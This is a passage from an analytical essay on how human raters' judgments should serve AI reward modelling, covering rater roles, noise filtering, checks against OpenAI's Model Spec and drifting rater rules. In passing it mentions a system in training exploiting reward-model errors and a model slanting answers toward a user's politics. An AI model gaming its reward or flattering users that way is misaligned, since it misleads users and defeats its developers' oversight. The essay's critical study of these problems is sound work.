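Disagreement among raters also needs different treatment in each case. Suppose 101 people judge whether a reply is harmful, and 61 think it is. If harmfulness is a matter of fact, and each person is independently right 60% of the time, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, so the developer can reasonably record the reply as harmful. If the question is what the community thinks, the answer is the split of roughly 60 to 40, and a single label would discard most of that information. If the group has the authority to decide, majority rule is the usual default, though a minority that loses every vote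 may have a fair complaint. If the raters are only standing in for the designers, the designers can read the reply and decide.

### Removing noise and bias

A regression equation fitted to a person's judgments can be more accurate than the person, because it leaves out their random errors. When raters provide evidence about a fact, removing those errors is an improvement. Correcting a known bias, such as a doctor's habit of overestimating one risk, is also an improvement in this case.

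When raters have authority, the developer has less freedom to replace their judgments with a recovered rule. Correcting a slip, such as a click on the wrong answer, respects what the rater meant to decide. But the rule also removes deliberate exceptions. A juror who usually convicts on a certain kind of evidence may acquit in one case, and no court would replace that verdict with the one the juror's past votes predict.

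Filtering out inconsistent raters raises the same problem. In PluriHarms, it reversed some of the majority verdicts on harm. If the raters were there to provide evidence, and the inconsistent ones were worse at recognising harm, the new verdicts are better. If they were a representative group with the authority to decide, the filter overturned some of the group's decisions by removing members' votes. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so the filter probably wouldn't exclude any one social group, but it could still shift the balance of opinion.

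### Mixing roles and choosing between them

Coyne considers extension and authority completely incompatible. Designers take away the independence that authority requires when they select raters who agree with them, calibrate raters with worked examples, or overrule them. Evidence and authority are easier to combine. The philosopher David Estlund, whom Coyne cites, thinks people have reason to comply with juries both because juries track the truth and because their members are randomly selected.

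Extension and evidence usually conflict, except when the designers want to follow an outside standard, such as medical fact. This exception weakens one of Coyne's own criticisms. InstructGPT's developers wanted raters to judge as they would, but they also asked applicants how well they could identify speech that was sensitive for different groups. Coyne finds this inconsistent, but the developers may have wanted to catch speech that those groups find hurtful, and raters who could identify it would serve that aim.

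Vague instructions can mix the roles by accident. InstructGPT's developers told raters to make sure outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, but in Coyne's view left it unclear whether to follow company policy, community standards or their own opinion. If different raters follow different standards, a rule recovered from their pooled choices will be hard to justify under any role. Coyne also warns that a company may present its raters as independent experts or as representatives of the public while keeping control of the result, which shifts the blame for harmful outputs onto people who had little control over them.

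To choose a role, Coyne first asks what kind of standard could settle the question:

| Question | Recommended role | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Is this advice about a dose correct? | Evidence about a fact | The answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion |
| Is it offensive to repeat the offensive words in a popular song? | Evidence about a community's views | Community standards settle it |
| Should the model sound excited or neutral? | Extension, perhaps with evidence about customers | There is no correct answer, and the company owns the product |
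| Should the model say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer? | Authority | There is a fact, but refusing to state it raises questions of democratic legitimacy |

Coyne therefore recommends a separate pipeline for each quality instead of one overall rating. This leaves open how much each quality should count. A rule under which one error cancels out 450 words, for example, sets a trade-off between errors and length. The rater may be a good judge of errors, and the company may be entitled to decide on length, but this does not settle who should decide how to weigh one against the other. Coyne applies the three roles to that question as well. This seems right, but it means that a rater with standing on each quality may still have none on the trade-offs between them.

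### The Model Spec as a check on extension

When raters stand in for the designers, a developer can compare a recovered rule with what the designers have written down. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't address.

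A developer could put the recovered rule into words, find the passages of the Spec that apply to each cue, and write pairs of answers on which the rule and the Spec disagree. Ben's rule of taking the more confident answer would quickly fail this test. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI wants models to be transparent about what they know and don't know, so its designers should prefer an honest "I'm not sure" to a confident guess.

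A rule that favours answers matching the user's politics would fail too. Users can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the model should not infer such a request from what it thinks the user wants to hear. Mowshowitz reproduces an example from the Spec that would make a good test pair. A user who once mentioned being a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision. The good answer gives both sides' views, while the bad one slants the summary against the court's conservative majority without saying so. A rater who shares the user's politics might well prefer the slanted answer.

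Other rules cannot be clearly judged against the Spec. OpenAI removed most of its detailed style guidance because it holds that style should suit each user, and it treats the user's feedback and context as the evidence of what suits them. The Spec therefore neither supports nor rules out Carla's preference for short answers, which matters only as a guide to what users want. Coyne would let the company decide on style, but OpenAI has largely left it to users. Raters may still receive separate style instructions, as Project Lily's contractors did.

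Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have so many reasons favouring one answer that they teach little about difficult cases. If so, the check is least informative where a rater and the designers are most likely to disagree, and the developer will have to ask the designers about those cases directly. The developer can't rely on comparing the rule with an existing model's behaviour instead, because OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. Agreement with the Spec also doesn't establish that a rule gets medical facts right or that the public would accept it, so the check is useful mainly when raters have the role of extension.

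### Prediction, process and normative standards

Researchers disagree about whether a recovered rule must match how raters decide or only predict their judgements. Most reward modelling proceeds as if prediction were enough. Cousins and colleagues oppose this practice and describe the standard tools as agnostic about how people reach their decisions. There is still a good case for it, because users receive outputs, not the rater's thoughts, and two rules that scored every possible output alike would train the same system. Prediction is also much easier to measure than process. But the two rules would have to agree on every output that training might produce, and developers can measure agreement only on a sample.

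Cousins and colleagues argue that a model should also match how people decide. A model with the wrong structure can make large errors on new cases, and a system in training may learn to exploit those errors. They also argue that in fields such as medicine, people expect an AI to justify its decisions much as a human would, and trust it more deeply if they understand its reasoning and find it agreeable. They quote an interview participant who worried that AI systems don't think like humans: "what they might think should be ranked as priority, I may not". But that complaint is largely about priorities, which a weighted sum could get right without copying the steps anyone uses to decide.

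Process fidelity is therefore useful mostly as evidence that a rule will generalize to new cases. It matters for its own sake when a system has to give reasons, as when a hospital explains to one patient why another got the kidney. Even then, a faithful copy may give reasons that don't reassure the patient, for example that the system ignored a two-year difference in waiting time because a rater found that easier.

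Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that neither kind of match is enough without a standard for how the system ought to behave. They regard preferences as products of a person's values and reasons, so even a genuine preference is open to criticism. They also point out that raters seldom report what they want for themselves. Someone who judges how well a reply follows instructions is applying a standard, and a machine can learn that standard from their choices. In the paper's view, the right target is the standard that suits the system's role. For a general chatbot, they propose the ideal of a good assistant, who admits uncertainty about what a person wants, leaves hard choices to that person, lets the person's values develop without manipulating them, and respects other people.

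Even with perfect data, a rule recovered from raters can be the wrong target if it leaves out or outvotes the people most affected. In an example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, most users say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted short stories. A reward model that predicted these answers perfectly, and even reproduced the users' reasoning, would still leave out the copyright owners, who the researchers suggest might deserve a veto. Similarly, if most raters don't notice that a remark demeans a particular group, a rule fitted to the majority will score it as harmless. The researchers suggest giving more weight to the people most directly affected, because fairness requires it or because those people tend to know more about the harm.

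An obvious objection is that someone still has to choose the standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate and agree on its standards. Until that happens, a developer will choose, and may use an appealing ideal to override what people want. *Positive Alignment* (2026) allows for standards suited to a system's role that may sometimes override preferences to support people's relationships and institutions. Without a procedure to limit such overrides, that would give developers a lot of power.

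Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also seem too generous about current practice in thinking that RLHF, which researchers describe as alignment with preferences, already aligns systems with standards such as helpfulness. Asking raters about helpfulness doesn't ensure that they judge it. One may reward information and another comfort, and Ben will judge by tone whatever he is asked. To learn the standard from their choices, a developer has to separate the raters' understanding of it from their shortcuts, and recovering their rules is one way to do that. A recovered rule then helps the developer find the target, and should itself be the target only where it agrees with the standard.

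### A consistent rater who rewards confidence

Ben's rule is stable and recoverable, but he doesn't know the facts, and an overseer who wants honest answers would reject the rule. How much his judgment should count depends on the question. It is poor evidence about boiling points, but if a company polled a representative sample of users about tone, his preference for confident replies would count as much as anyone else's.

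A developer following Coyne's advice could learn about accuracy from people who check facts and about tone from people like Ben. The two overlap in factual answers, where users also judge from the tone how far to rely on what they read. The developer should therefore reward confidence in those answers only when the evidence justifies it, even if every user in the poll enjoys confident replies. In a pep talk before a race, confidence is most of what the user wants, so Ben's rule might be a good target.

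### A rule that grows simpler

Some participants in the larger kidney survey relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. For example, a participant might begin by weighing dependents, drinking and years of life gained, but look only at years gained by the fifth session. Keswani and colleagues distinguish legitimate changes, which reflect new reasoning or values, from arbitrary ones caused by factors such as fatigue or inattention. The earlier rule is the better target if the participant was only tired, and the later one is better if it reflects a settled judgment.

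Researchers still face this question when they choose an algorithm. Some methods give recent choices more weight, which works well if a rater's judgment has settled but makes the effect of fatigue worse. Methods that treat inconsistent answers as noise may discard a real change of mind.

The timing of the change could help distinguish fatigue from a settled judgment. Fatigue should build up during a session and wear off in the days before the next one, so the more complicated rule should return at the start of each session, whereas a settled judgment should carry over. Half a session contains only 30 choices, too few to fit eight weights for one person, so a researcher would have to pool participants or design pairs on which the two rules disagree. Someone who was bored with the whole survey would also carry the simpler rule over, so carryover alone would not establish a settled judgment.

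Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need people's reasons as well as their choices. A researcher could show the participant both rules, along with some pairs for which the rules give different answers, and ask which rule should stand. OpenAI takes a similar approach to users who contradict themselves. In an example Mowshowitz discusses, a user tells the model not to let them order sweets on impulse, and later asks for a lava cake. The model checks before ordering, but complies if the user acknowledges the earlier instruction and still wants the cake. Mowshowitz would let people bind themselves more firmly. A rater's explicit choice between two rules is better evidence than the fact that one came later, although the rater may still rationalise the change.

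Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that values can drift, or adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings, without the person becoming better informed. The participant may simply have come to care less about dependents, which is neither an improvement nor a lapse, so no test of attention or knowledge would favour either rule. If the participant is voting as a member of a group with authority, the current view probably has the stronger claim, because a new vote replaces an old one. If the participant is providing evidence about how hospitals should allocate kidneys, the later view has no such advantage, and the developer should compare the reasons for each view.

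### A rater trained to fit the model

Developers can also make a rule easier to recover by training raters to use it, as in the delivery-game experiments that taught people to judge by regret or summed reward. Successful training improves both stability and match, because raters then follow a rule the developer already knows, but it doesn't make that rule a better one to follow.

If the raters' role is to extend the designers' judgment, training them is ordinary instruction. Coyne mentions a 2019 project whose designers gave raters about 100 of their own comparisons as examples. If the raters' role is to provide evidence, training helps when it teaches them to see the facts better, perhaps by checking sources, but the developer can no longer treat their agreement as independent confirmation. If all 101 raters in the harmfulness example had learned to apply one rule that is right 60% of the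 time, they would make the same mistakes, and their majority would be right only 60% of the time instead of 98%.

Training raters does the most damage when their judgments are supposed to have authority. A group that has learned to answer as the designers would can't show that the public approves of the result. The delivery-game researchers knew what their participants were meant to value because they had set the rewards. A developer who trains people to rate chatbot answers has no such record, and would struggle to tell whether the training had changed their values as well as their decision rule. Comparing them with untrained raters would show that their choices differ, but not why. The developer could at least explain the purpose of the training afterwards and ask the raters whether they accept the rule.

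Raters can also come to fit a model without deliberate training. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences partly through their interactions with AI systems. A system that satisfies those preferences may therefore respect people's agency, or it may have shaped what they want, and their satisfaction can't show which. Ben may have learned to associate confidence with correctness from years of fluent chatbot answers. If so, a reward model trained on his choices would reinforce a habit he picked up from earlier chatbots.
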